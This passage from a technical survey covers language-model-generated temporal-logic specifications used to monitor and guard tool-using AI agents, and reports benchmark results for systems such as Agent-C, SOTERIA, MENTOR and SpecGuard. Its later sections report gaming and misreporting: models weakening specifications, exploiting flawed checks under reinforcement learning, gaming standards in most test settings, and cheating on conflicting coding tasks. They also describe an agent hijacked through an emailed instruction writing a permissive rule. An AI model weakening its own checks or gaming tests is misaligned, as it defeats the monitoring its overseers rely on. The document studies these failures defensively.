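|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 61.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 22.9% | 42.7% |

The percentages leave out documents where an agent produced nothing usable. Longer texts caused more disagreement. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, agreement was 78.6% for conditions with one to three limits and 15.4% for those with eight or more.

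The figures don't separate the effects of the models' abilities from those of their instructions. Maji told the first agent to read the text literally and the second to work out what the doctors intended, so even two copies of one model could be expected to disagree sometimes. The different instructions also make it hard to explain why agreement fell so sharply when the two GPT-4.1 models swapped roles.

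Agreement between agents is weak evidence that a formalisation is correct. The study had no answer key, and in one case the two agents agreed on a condition that no patient could meet. A satisfiability check would have caught that. In another case, the second agent's program called the first agent's condition, so the two were bound to agree. Removing this case lowers the rate in the third row to 13.2%. In an earlier version of the experiment, the verifier reported a match for 50 of 52 documents, but both agents had started from the same list of extracted facts. The difficult reading had already been done for them, so they had little room to disagree.

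A solver can compare two LTLf formulas without a program in between. The shop could have two models translate its policy separately and send only the disagreements to the manager, each with a trace that one formula accepts and the other rejects. But if both models chose the same reading, the manager would not be asked about it.

### Properties that copy faulty behaviour

A model that writes a property is often given the code or logs of the system the property will check, because they contain names and details that the written requirement leaves out. If the system is faulty, the model may write the faulty behavior into the property as if it were required.

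Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured this with program contracts. They gave three models a requirement and a C program and asked for a contract, without saying whether the program was correct. The program was faulty in 903 cases. Frama-C, a verifier for C, then tried to prove that the program met the contract. This proof should fail if the program is faulty and the contract is faithful. If the proof succeeded for a faulty program, the contract either was too weak to exclude the fault or described what the program did instead of what the requirement said.

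| Model | Contracts with valid syntax | Correct | Misled by the code | Too weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 235 | 27 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 222 | 48 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 513 | 219 | 36 | 33 |

Each model wrote a correct contract for only about a quarter of the 903 programs. Most of the other contracts had invalid syntax, were wrong in some other way or were too complicated for the researchers' tests to classify. The code misled the models in 3% to 5% of all cases, more often than they wrote a contract that was merely too weak.

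The true share is probably higher, because the "misled" label applies only when the proof succeeds, and proofs about programs with loops usually fail regardless of the contract. On the 72 faulty programs with no loops or branches, the code misled GPT-5.4-mini 17 times, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 11 times and GPT-5.5 7 times (10% to 24% of the time). These counts are approximate, because the researchers assigned the labels automatically from up to 40 test runs per contract, and the labels agreed only moderately with human judgement. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning modes.

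Wang and colleagues had each model work out the expected behaviour from the requirement alone, then write the contract with access to the code and revise it using the verifier's feedback. This raised the total number of correct contracts for faulty programs from 676 to 799 out of 2,709. Nearly all of the gain came from the revisions, but GPT-5.5 did best after the first round and then got worse. A proof can fail because either the contract or the program is wrong. If the program is wrong and the model revises the contract instead, it can replace a correct contract with one that fits the faulty code.

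An agent's recorded runs could mislead a model in the same way. Suppose the shop's policy requires a verification before every refund, but agents have been skipping it for amounts under $20. A model that reads both the policy and the logs might write a rule with a $20 exception, and every recorded run would pass. The study doesn't measure how often this would happen with temporal rules. Still, it is safer to write the rule from the policy alone and use the logs only to test it, even though this loses some of the detail that helps with grounding. When a recorded run violates the rule, a person should decide whether the run or the rule is wrong.

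### What people can check

Most of these checks end with a person answering a question, and people misread temporal logic too. The study in *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) began after two of the researchers attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake when introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

Three classes of students in a logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before took part in surveys over two years. They translated short formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether given traces satisfied given formulas. Participants made mistakes in all three tasks. They made the most errors when writing formulas from English and did fairly well at reading them. Common mistakes were misunderstanding "eventually" and "until", and leaving out "always" or adding it by accident. Language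 models also have trouble with "until", so a person reviewing a generated formula could share the misunderstanding that made it wrong.

Translating a short formula is easier than deciding whether it rules out everything it should. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people on the harder task, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Participants saw a simple game of capture the flag and a rule in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that adds numerical values and time limits. They had to say whether every plan that satisfied the rule would win the game, whether some plan that satisfied it could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it.

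Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly on average. Half of the rules were valid, so someone who called every rule valid would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards approval. They were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that were too weak and allowed a loss. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but tended to be overconfident.

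Siu and colleagues presented rules as formulas, indented English text or decision trees, and found no significant difference in accuracy. This is discouraging for systems that translate a formula back into English and ask the user to approve it. But the English followed the formula symbol by symbol, so a more natural summary might work better.

There is less evidence on whether example runs help. Mendoza and colleagues argue that judging one run is easier than judging a formula, but they didn't test this on people. Greenman and colleagues found that people made errors when judging runs, but their participants had to apply a formula to each run. A manager who looks at (confirm, refund, refund) only needs to know what the shop allows. This is very likely an easier question, although a manager who tends to approve formulas may also tend to approve runs. The shop could measure that tendency by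 mixing in a few runs it knows are unacceptable.

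## Running agents under generated properties

A property can pass every check in the previous section and still work badly on a live agent. It may block calls that nobody thought to test, and the agent may not recover after a block. To find out whether generated properties work as well as hand-written ones, researchers have to run the same agent under both.

### Equal scores under two specifications

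*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports such a comparison. Its system, Agent-C, records each call with its result and relevant facts from the database, and uses a solver to check whether a proposed call would break the rules. If it would, the agent's model has to produce a different call. With open-weight models, Agent-C can intervene while the model is still writing the call and make it regenerate only the offending part.

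The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the tool descriptions and retail policy from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and asked it to write specifications. An agent running on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, then handled the benchmark's ordinary customer requests with these specifications enforced. It conformed in 100% of runs and succeeded in 42.11% of tasks, where success means completing the task without a violation. Both figures were the same with the hand-written specifications. Without enforcement, the agent conformed in 23.48% of runs and succeeded in 11.30%.

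The 100% conformance rate is weak evidence of the generated rules' quality. Agent-C blocks every call that would break the specification in force, so each run conforms even if the specification is wrong. Task success isn't a sensitive test either, because a rule that is too weak changes the outcome only if the agent tries something the rule should have blocked, and ordinary requests rarely lead it to do that. The researchers also wrote 17 retail tasks in which customers try to get around the policy, for example by changing someone else's order, but they report the generated specifications' results only for the ordinary requests. Equal totals can also come from successes on different tasks.

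The paper prints both specifications for the tool that reads a customer's profile. The hand-written one requires the agent to first find the customer's ID from an email address, or from a name and postcode, and then allows it to read only the profile with that ID. The generated one is much longer and begins with six conditions about other tools, such as those for cancelling an order or changing its address. Each requires the agent to have read a profile before using that tool. The researchers call such checks extraneous because the specifications of other tools cover them.

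These six conditions would also rarely block anything, because they are joined by "or" and each holds vacuously if the agent never calls its tool. A run therefore violates the group only if the agent misuses all six tools. If the conditions were joined by "and", they would forbid any change to an order until the agent had read a profile, which the hand-written rule for cancellations doesn't require.

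The rest of the generated specification requires a successful search by email, but the printed text doesn't require the profile to belong to the customer found. As printed, the specification would let a customer identify themselves and then see another customer's profile. The listing stops before its closing brackets, so the full version may contain the missing condition. The researchers consider both specifications correct, but a test in which nobody asks for another customer's profile could not detect the difference between them.

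People had also done much of the grounding for Claude in advance. The prompt included a complete specification for one tool and a list of ready-made tests, such as whether an order belongs to a given customer.

### Inspected specifications and verified plans

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, combine generated specifications with human inspection. A language model reads the policy and the tool definitions and drafts two kinds of formula. A tool contract sets a precondition and a postcondition for a single call, and a policy specification relates several calls. For example, an airline agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that none of its flights has been flown:

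∀c: cancel. ∃c′: check. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

Here c′ ≺ c means c′ happened before c. This is the precedence pattern with argument matching, which the plain pattern lacks.

People then check the policy clause by clause to make sure that every enforceable rule about changing data has at least one formula. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24 formulas for airline service, 33 for retail and 41 for Toolathlon. During the audit, He and colleagues corrected formulas that misstated the policy and added missing ones. Their account of the audit gives no count of these changes, so it doesn't show how accurate the drafts were.

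Before the agent calls any tool, a model writes a plan, which is a graph of steps with conditions for moving between them. The Dafny verifier checks that every call meets its contract, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path obeys the policy. In the paper's example, a plan looks up a reservation and cancels it if the customer booked within the last 24 hours. Dafny rejects the plan because it never checks whether any of the flights have already been flown, and the model has to revise it.

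Checking plans in advance also helps with "eventually" rules. One Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, and the verifier can reject a plan that omits this step. If no plan passes within eight retries, the agent uses a partly verified one. A monitor checks every call whether or not the plan was fully verified. If it blocks a call, the agent can consult the remaining steps of the plan.

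The table shows the percentage of tasks agents completed for two of the four models tested. "Best rival" is the highest score among three other guardrail systems.

| Model and benchmark | Completed, no guardrail | Completed safely, no guardrail | Completed safely, best rival | Completed safely, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 64.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 53.5 | 46.5 | 38.6 | 90.4 |
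| Claude Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 30.2 | 11.6 | 9.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 48.0 | 34.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, retail | 27.2 | 20.2 | 19.3 | 35.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Toolathlon | 11.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 11.6 |

Enforcement reduced the share of Toolathlon tasks that Opus 4.6 completed, whether safely or not, from 30.2% to 18.6%. But the share completed safely rose, because most of the tasks it completed without enforcement had involved breaking a rule. In the airline and retail tests, Opus completed more tasks with Soteria than without it.

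As with Agent-C, Soteria's runs had no violations by design. The gains in completed tasks are better evidence, but they come partly from planning. In the airline test with GPT-5.4-mini, an unverified plan alone raised safe completion from 34% to 44%. The rate rose to 46% when the plan was verified, to 50% when ready-made sub-plans for standard procedures were added, and to 60% with the monitor. The full system cost about four times as much per task as the unguarded agent. The experiment therefore supports using generated specifications with a planner after people have corrected them. He and colleagues did not run agents under the uncorrected drafts.

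### What the final answer leaves out

Elkoussy and Perez show why an agent's steps should be scored separately from its answer. In their example, an agent answers the same question about a code repository twice and gives the same correct answer. In one run it searches the code and reads the relevant file, and in the other it answers from memory. The first run satisfies three properties that the second violates: a search comes before the answer, the agent reads a file, and every name in the answer appears in some tool's result. The difference matters because an answer from memory can become wrong when the code changes.

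They combine such properties into a compliance score,

C = 1 − (total weight of the violated properties) / (total weight of all properties).

Suppose the shop gives verification a weight of 3, and the lookup and the confirmation a weight of 1 each. A run that violates only the verification rule scores 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. With equal weights it would score 0.67, and the omission would look minor, as skipped identity checks did in AgentPex's averages.

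A bad run isn't always the agent's fault. Xiao and colleagues therefore divide a contract into an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee the agent must meet. The assumption might be that an authorisation service supplies valid refund limits, and the guarantee that the agent stays within them. If the service fails, the contract records a broken assumption rather than a violation by the agent. The same contract can be used to block calls during a run and to grade the run afterwards. For safety properties, the verdicts during and after the run always agree, provided the assumption holds.

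An agent can score much higher on its outcomes than on its steps. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), the best agent scored 97.7% when only its decision counted, and between 60% and 66% when code also checked the steps behind it. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) found a related flaw in SOP-Bench, a benchmark of business procedures. The benchmark's tool for registering patients ignored its inputs and returned the stored correct answer, and the scorer ignored them too. In 68% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes for an unguarded Qwen3-8B agent, the agent had registered a patient with details that contradicted its earlier lookups.

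The safe success rate (SSR) combines outcome and conduct. For run i, let Rᵢ be 1 if the final state is correct and 0 otherwise, and let Vᵢ be 1 if the agent broke at least one rule and 0 otherwise. Over n runs,

SSR = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ).

If the shop's agent handles 60 of 100 requests correctly but skips the verification in 15 of those 60, its success rate is 60% and its safe success rate is 45%. An agent that refuses every request breaks no rules, but its safe success rate is 0%.

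### Where the 94% and the 5% come from

In their survey, Dantas and colleagues cite one study in which a verifier stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents' safe success rate stayed under 5% in most settings. The study's original results don't support this summary's apparent implication that enforcement eliminated nearly all the useful work.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, with three runs of each task. In one version, the agent acted directly. In another, the same model also planned each step and checked each proposed action against written policy rules. This verifier was a prompted language model, not a formal monitor. After three rejections in one turn, it let the last proposal through, which happened in fewer than 1.5% of runs. The table gives the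 percentage of tasks completed.

| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

Safe completion was already below 3% without the verifier, so enforcement can't have caused the low figures. The verifier caught 94% of non-compliant proposals in one of the four settings, GPT-OSS-20B in retail.

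Nearly all the violations in that setting were invented identifiers, which appeared in 93.7% of runs. In one run without a verifier, a customer declined to give personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this, and the benchmark counted the task as a success. Sah and colleagues found that a verifier that only reads text has trouble telling where an identifier came from. They propose using ordinary code to reject any identifier that no earlier tool call returned. The low safe success rate is therefore due to a gap in enforcement as well as the agent's conduct.

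It may also reflect a rule that is too strong. The audit counted any identifier that did not come from retrieved data as a violation. Read literally, the rule forbids even an order number that the customer typed in. If the audit applied it that way, some of the "unsafe" successes were harmless.

Rejections alone did little to reduce task completion. Agents completed 18.7% of tasks in runs with a rejection but no tool error, 21.3% in runs with neither, and 7.7% in runs with both. The clearest drawback was the extra computation, as the versions with planning and checking used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Sah and colleagues call this overhead the verifier tax.

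A small model can do far better under enforcement, as Agent-C's 42.11% on retail tasks from the same benchmark shows. But the two studies aren't directly comparable, because they defined violations differently and Agent-C used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate customers, while Sah and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter model.

### Telling the agent what to do next

Blocking an agent's actions can prevent harm without helping the agent finish its task. In *OSGuard* (2026), adding a guardrail to agents that operate computers left the share of runs that completed the task safely unchanged at 62.2%. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe, successful one and stopped another unsafe run, but it also stopped a run that would have succeeded.

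Elkoussy and Perez compared two responses to a violation. When their monitor blocked the call and issued a warning, compliance improved for five of seven models, even though the monitor let the call through if the agent repeated it exactly. When the monitor ended the run after repeated violations, four of the seven models did worse than with either warnings or no enforcement, because they had no chance to recover.

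MENTOR also suggests a permitted call. Claude Opus 5 first translates a manual into temporal formulas and limits on arguments. A separate agent invents test runs and labels them according to the manual, and the translator revises the formulas until they agree with the labels or it runs out of attempts. Because both agents run on the same model, they could easily misread the manual in the same way.

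Code then treats the formulas as a game between the agent and its environment. At each point in a run, it computes which calls would break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable, and which would bring the agent closer to meeting its obligations. If the shop's agent tried to refund order 17 before verifying it, MENTOR would block the call, quote the rule and suggest verifying order 17.

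MENTOR also treats ending the run as a call, `done`, and blocks it while an obligation remains. An agent that had paid a refund would have to send the confirmation before it could stop. This enforces "eventually" rules further than an ordinary monitor can, but it doesn't guarantee that they are met, because in the main tests MENTOR stopped blocking after 25 tool calls.

Anand and colleagues measured the share of tasks on which an agent succeeded in all five runs. With MENTOR, GPT-5.4 mini's share rose from 21% to 40% in retail and from 34% to 61% in airline service. Claude Haiku 4.5's share rose from 23% to 26% in retail and from 55% to 64% in airline service. The researchers adapted these tasks so that the agent worked from a written request, because MENTOR can't yet handle conversations with customers.

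Guidance helps more in some domains than in others. The researchers used the same translation process to write rules for AgentSpec, which, unlike MENTOR, blocks calls without suggesting others. With a Qwen3-8B agent, AgentSpec scored 19% and MENTOR 58% on IT operations tasks, but on retail tasks AgentSpec scored 33% and MENTOR 31%. MENTOR's rule language is also richer, so guidance may not explain all of the gain in operations.

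### How much of the loss comes from the properties

The MENTOR tests used the benchmark's own evaluator, so a wrong rule could lower the score. They are therefore more informative about generated properties than tests that score runs against the same rules being enforced. In one experiment, Anand and colleagues kept the enforcement method the same and varied both the agent and the model that wrote the specification. The table shows the percentage of operations tasks on which the agent succeeded in all three runs, with rules from four of the five models tested.

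| Agent | GPT-5.5 wrote the rules | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 47 | 38 | 9 | 11 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 68 | 64 | 34 | 34 |
| Gemma 4, small version | 79 | 75 | 68 | 55 |

Scores differ along a row because of the properties and down a column because of the agent. The Qwen3 agent scored 34 percentage points lower under a weaker specification than under the best one. Under the best specification, Llama scored 32 points below Gemma. In this domain, bad properties and a weak agent lowered scores by about the same amount.

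The specification mattered less in retail, where the Qwen3 agent's scores ranged from 28% with rules from GPT-5.6-luna to 46% with rules from Claude Sonnet. In operations, the same agent scored only half as high with Claude Sonnet's rules as with GPT-5.5's. A model that writes good rules for one policy therefore may not write good rules for another. The experiment had no hand-written specification, so it can't show how far the best generated rules fall short of one.

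Even good formulas fail if the monitor's inputs are wrong. MENTOR uses a language model to extract the values its formulas need from requests and free-text tool results. In one domain, with the same formulas, the Qwen3 agent scored 80% when GPT-4.1 extracted the values and between 2% and 7% when any of five untuned open-weight models did. In retail, the choice of extraction model made little difference.

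Some agents also fail to use good advice. In the same domain, Llama succeeded in all five runs on only 9% of tasks when it received MENTOR's advice as text. It reached 42% when MENTOR controlled its output directly, blocking forbidden tool names and making useful ones more likely. The same control lowered Qwen3 from 77% to 37%, so the better method depends on the agent.

Agent-C's results show how much the agent matters when the rules are fixed and hand-written. When the system simply asked the model for a new call after each violation, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 36.52% of retail tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 80.46%. Better rules could have closed that 44-point gap only if the existing ones hindered the smaller model more.

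The failures in the study by Sah and colleagues divide in a similar way. GPT-OSS-20B failed 77% of the airline tasks without any verifier, so the rules can't have caused those failures. It completed the other 23%, but always with a violation. Better rules and a stricter monitor could have blocked those violations, but the safe success rate would have risen only if the agent had then found a permitted way to finish.

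## When the system under test also writes the test

In the experiments above, the agent couldn't change the properties it was verified against while it worked. An agent that writes its own properties can pass by weakening them instead of behaving better.

Replacing a property with a weaker one can raise the pass rate but can't lower it, because if formula φ implies formula ψ, every run that satisfies φ also satisfies ψ. Suppose the shop's agent replaces "verify before every refund" with "verify before every refund over $1,000". The second rule follows from the first, and nearly every run will satisfy it. The formula "true" has a pass rate of 100%. A high pass rate therefore means little unless something other than the agent's success keeps the property strong.

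An agent can end up with a weak property without intending to. There are three main causes:

- The writer and the agent make the same honest mistake. If both assume that last week's verification still counts, the agent skips the check and the rule allows it.
- Training rewards a model for passing, so the model learns to write properties that are easy to pass.
- An attacker takes control of the agent, perhaps through an instruction in an email, and the agent writes a property that permits the attack.

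### Honest mistakes that nobody notices

Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 faulty checks in their catalogue of agent workflows, which shows how easily honest mistakes survive review. They describe all 47 as vacuous, but their breakdown is more mixed. Twenty checks accepted damaged work, and another 14 still did so after a partial repair. These 34 faults were the dangerous kind. Of the rest, 11 checks reported that they couldn't run when they should have rejected the work, and two rejected good work. One check meant to confirm that a set of accounts balanced also accepted an empty ledger.

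That total is a count of faults, so the researchers also measured a rate. They searched their own test suite for tests that pass when there is nothing to test, and found 14 among 2,811 (0.5%). Three of the 14 were security tests, which still passed after the researchers removed all the tools those tests were meant to inspect.

The 23.3% error rate of the repaired checks comes from a separate test of 60 outputs that had kept their structure but lost their content. The checks wrongly accepted 14 of them, and the margin of error for the rate runs from 14% to 35%. Ten of the 14 passed because a rule about every item in a collection is true when the collection is empty.

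A second kind of fault is closer to an agent that writes its own test. Bhardwaj and colleagues call a check self-attested if the thing being checked supplies the answer. For example, their system recorded which check had approved each step, but it took the name from the check itself, which could have supplied a false one. Two AI agents that hadn't written the code found three such faults. The researchers' main method could not have found them, because it damages only an agent's work, not the checking software.

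It matters whether a check writer and an agent built on the same model would make the same mistakes. In a companion study that Bhardwaj and colleagues cite, one copy of a model handed its work to another, and both failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Switching to a different model reduced the overlap, but switching vendor alone did not. However, the second copy may sometimes have failed because it received bad work, and both copies were doing tasks rather than writing checks. The researchers propose, but have not run, an experiment pairing agents with checks written by the same model and by a different one.

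### What training rewards

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce whatever earned a reward. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) used this method to train a seven-billion-parameter model to write verified programs in Dafny. Each of the 618 training tasks had an English description, a formal specification and an empty program to fill in. The model earned 1 point if the program verified and 0.1 if it compiled but didn't verify. It earned nothing if the program didn't compile or if the model had changed the specification. On 265 other tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

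Tan then read the programs logged for five of those tasks. Many were very short and passed because of flaws in the specifications. One specification required only that the result not be negative, so a program could meet it without solving the problem. Another included a function that already computed the answer, and the model's program called it. That program is correct, so the exercise was poor rather than the specification weak. These five tasks show that the model exploited such flaws, but they are too few to show how much of the improvement came from doing so.

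To address this, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny tasks on difficulty, how faithfully the specification matched the description, and whether the specification gave away the answer, then kept the 1,149 that passed. With these tasks, the average reward on unseen tasks peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. Tan later trained a 30-billion-parameter model that had up to four attempts per task and lost points for changing a specification. It finished with 31.1% of unseen tasks verified. The thesis's abstract compares this with an earlier 9.7%, but that figure is the smaller model's average reward with one attempt per task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one change.

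The model in this study did not write the specifications and gained nothing by altering them. The study shows that training can lead a model to existing weaknesses in specifications, but not that a model would introduce them. However, a model that writes its own specifications wouldn't have to search for a weak one.

Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Re:Form*, where they trained models to write specifications for finished programs. When the reward depended only on compiling and verifying, the verifier accepted more and more specifications, but the share at least as strong as a reference specification kept falling. The models left out clauses that were hard to prove and wrote trivial ones instead.

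The researchers then added a reward for specifications that covered every input the reference covered and guaranteed at least as much about the output. This stopped the decline, though the share that verified fell slightly. The references came from another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they could be wrong, but the model in training couldn't weaken them. For temporal rules, the equivalent would be to reward any formula that implies the shop's own. That could help train a writer on rules the shop already has, but it can't check a rule that has no reference.

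In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do without a reference. They run the program on sample inputs and change the outputs to get results that the program could not have produced. Half of the maximum reward depends on how many of these a specification rejects, and trivial specifications earn nothing. With this method, a seven-billion-parameter model's specifications rejected 24.3% of the impossible results, up from 18.2%, so most were still accepted. In a smaller model, removing the part of the reward for rejecting them lowered the share rejected from 22.2% to 19.1%.

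The standard here is the program itself, so if the program is faulty, the specification with the highest score describes the fault.

A model gains nothing by weakening a specification if its developers penalise every change to it. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the specification in each submission with the original. A complete proof of the original scores between 2 and 3, a partial proof of it between 0 and 1, and a proof of an altered specification between −1 and 0. After this training, models verified up to 93.5% of unseen programs on one benchmark, compared with 66.1% before. The penalty discourages changes to a specification, but it can't show that the original was too weak, which was the problem in Tan's first experiment.

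### How often models game a standard

The second and third causes matter more because models often exploit flawed standards. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested leading models from 2025 in eight settings where an unwanted action would score well. Three settings involved coding, and the others included customer service and sales. Every model gamed the standard in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often on average, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

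The researchers compared four pairs of open-weight models, each with one model from before reinforcement learning for reasoning and one from after. The later model gamed the standard more often in every pair, with increases of 32% to 170% over the earlier rate. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. Greater ability may explain part of this, since some of the earlier models struggled to get far enough in the harder settings to game anything.

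Instructions only partly prevented gaming. Telling models not to use a particular trick lowered the gaming rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that a developer would rarely know every trick in advance. Letting models decline an impossible task greatly reduced gaming by OpenAI's models and Grok, but left the other models' rates unchanged or slightly higher.

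Other people wrote the standards these models faced, so the rates don't measure how often a model would write a weak property for itself. But they suggest that developers can't rely on a model to ignore a weak property once it exists.

### Proving that a task is defective

Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, try to find a faulty standard before an agent starts work. Their system is for coding tasks, which come with a description and a set of tests. If the tests contradict the description, the agent can't satisfy both. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 81% of such tasks. The system works in three steps:

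1. A language model reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a specification in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.
2. A separate call translates the tests into formal statements, without correcting them.
3. A third call matches the statements with the specification, and Lean checks whether any program could satisfy both.

A proof of conflict shows that no program f meets both the specification and the tests, or formally, ¬∃f (Spec(f) ∧ Test(f)). The shop would have such a conflict if its policy required verification before every refund and one of its tests required the agent to complete the run (lookup, refund).

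The researchers altered the tests for 349 tasks to contradict the task descriptions. The table compares SpecGuard with a panel of model judgements, both using GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Outcome | SpecGuard | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict found | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Conflict missed | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Undecided | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarm on an unaltered task | 6.0% | 2.3% |

The judge found slightly more conflicts than SpecGuard, but SpecGuard seldom cleared a defective task because it left doubtful cases undecided. A developer who also held back the undecided tasks would catch about 92% of the conflicts but delay about 24% of the sound tasks. The detection rate was highest with Claude Fable 5, at 72.8%, and the rate of formal proof was highest with GPT-5.6 Sol, at 51.1%.

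Each proof is about the formal versions of the description and the tests, so it is only as reliable as the translation. Biyani and Dvijotham inspected 60 formalisations behind successful proofs and judged 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. They also traced 69% of 99 wrong verdicts to the third step, a form of grounding in which the system has to connect the specification with the tests. This step caused far more errors than the specifications themselves. Of 22 real conflicts from software projects, the system proved eight, detected a ninth by running the specification, missed one and left 12 undecided.

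One model does all three jobs, so a single misreading of the description could affect every step. An attacker who could edit the description would also defeat the system, which trusts that text completely. SpecGuard checks only for contradictions, so it misses properties that require too little. The formula "true", for example, is consistent with every policy. To catch a weak property, a solver would have to check whether that property *implies* an independently written one, such as the shop's own rule.

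### Dividing the work

The table lists five ways to divide the work and shows whether each protects against the three causes of weak properties. In the second, third and fourth, the agent can't change the rules once work has begun.

| Arrangement | Shared mistakes | Training pressure | Compromised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes its own properties | no | no | no |
| A separate call to the same model writes them first | very little | partly | yes, if the writer reads only trusted text |
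| A different model writes them first | partly | partly | yes, if the writer reads only trusted text |
| People approve each rule | partly | partly | yes, if they notice a bad rule |
| The agent may add restrictions but not remove them | no | existing rules stay in force | existing rules stay in force |

The evidence is clearest against the first arrangement, since the quality of specifications fell in *Re:Form*. That experiment used program contracts, but the incentive is the same for temporal rules.

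Writing the rules in a separate model call mainly protects against attack. Sapien's isolated generator, for instance, never receives the email that might hijack the agent. The separation also stops the agent from loosening a rule when a task gets hard. But both calls use the same trained model, so they share its misunderstandings and any tendency to write rules that are easy to satisfy.

A different model may not share those faults, especially if its training never rewarded it for the agent's success. There is some evidence that outsiders find faults in a check that its writer missed. Bhardwaj and colleagues showed agents from five command-line tools a workflow's purpose and an accepted piece of work, but hid the check. The agents devised 38 damaged versions of the work, which exposed 16 faults in the checks. This supports using other models to test rules, but it doesn't show that they write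 better ones. Two models that formalise a text separately can also agree on a wrong version.

In the add-only arrangement, the shop supplies a formula β and the agent can only join further formulas to it with "and". The monitor then enforces

β ∧ α₁ ∧ α₂ ∧ … ∧ αₖ.

Every run that satisfies the whole formula also satisfies β, so nothing the agent writes can permit what the shop has forbidden. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) proves a similar result for access rules. Under its assumptions, a new restriction can only reduce what the owner allowed, and an agent's rule can't create a permission. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) adopts the same principle and treats human approval as one of several conditions that an action must meet independently.

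Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a version of this for checks on finished work. If an ordinary program and a language-model judge both have to approve the work, adding the judge can't increase the number of bad results that pass, because an attacker who fools the judge still has to get past the program. The judge can, however, cause more good results to fail.

The guarantee depends on what counts as adding. If the agent adds a condition inside the rule, as in G((refund ∧ large) → O verify), the rule weakens because it no longer covers small refunds. The agent could also leave the formula alone and redefine verify so that a failed check satisfies it. The agent therefore must not control either the formula or the definitions of its propositions.

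Policies that mix "allow" and "forbid" rules are harder to protect. *When Answering Is Administering* (2026) explains that removing a rule from such a policy can widen permissions as much as adding one, and that several changes that each look harmless can together cancel someone else's rule. A program that approves changes therefore has to compare the whole policy before and after them.

Even when it works, the add-only arrangement can't make the agent write a useful rule. If β has no cap on total refunds, an honest agent may add one, but an agent trained to pass has no reason to. A compromised agent could add G ¬refund and block all refunds, though that would be easy to notice.

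### Whether people have to approve the rules

One argument for leaving people out is speed. Yan and colleagues cite an estimate that two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to write specifications for 50 beginner-level programs. An agent that needs a new policy for every task would wait far longer for a human reviewer than for a model. Human review also isn't very reliable, as the 47 faulty checks show.

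Models can write accurate specifications when a task is clear. On 187 competition-style problems, Biyani and Dvijotham proved that 180 of SpecGuard's specifications (96.3%) were equivalent to human-written ones.

The best reply is that those problems have right answers determined by their descriptions, which isn't true of many real instructions. In the main SpecGuard experiment, 51 of the 349 altered tests concerned behaviour that the description never mentioned. If an instruction leaves a point open, a model that formalises it has to decide the policy itself. Without a human-written reference, there would also have been nothing to compare the 187 specifications with.

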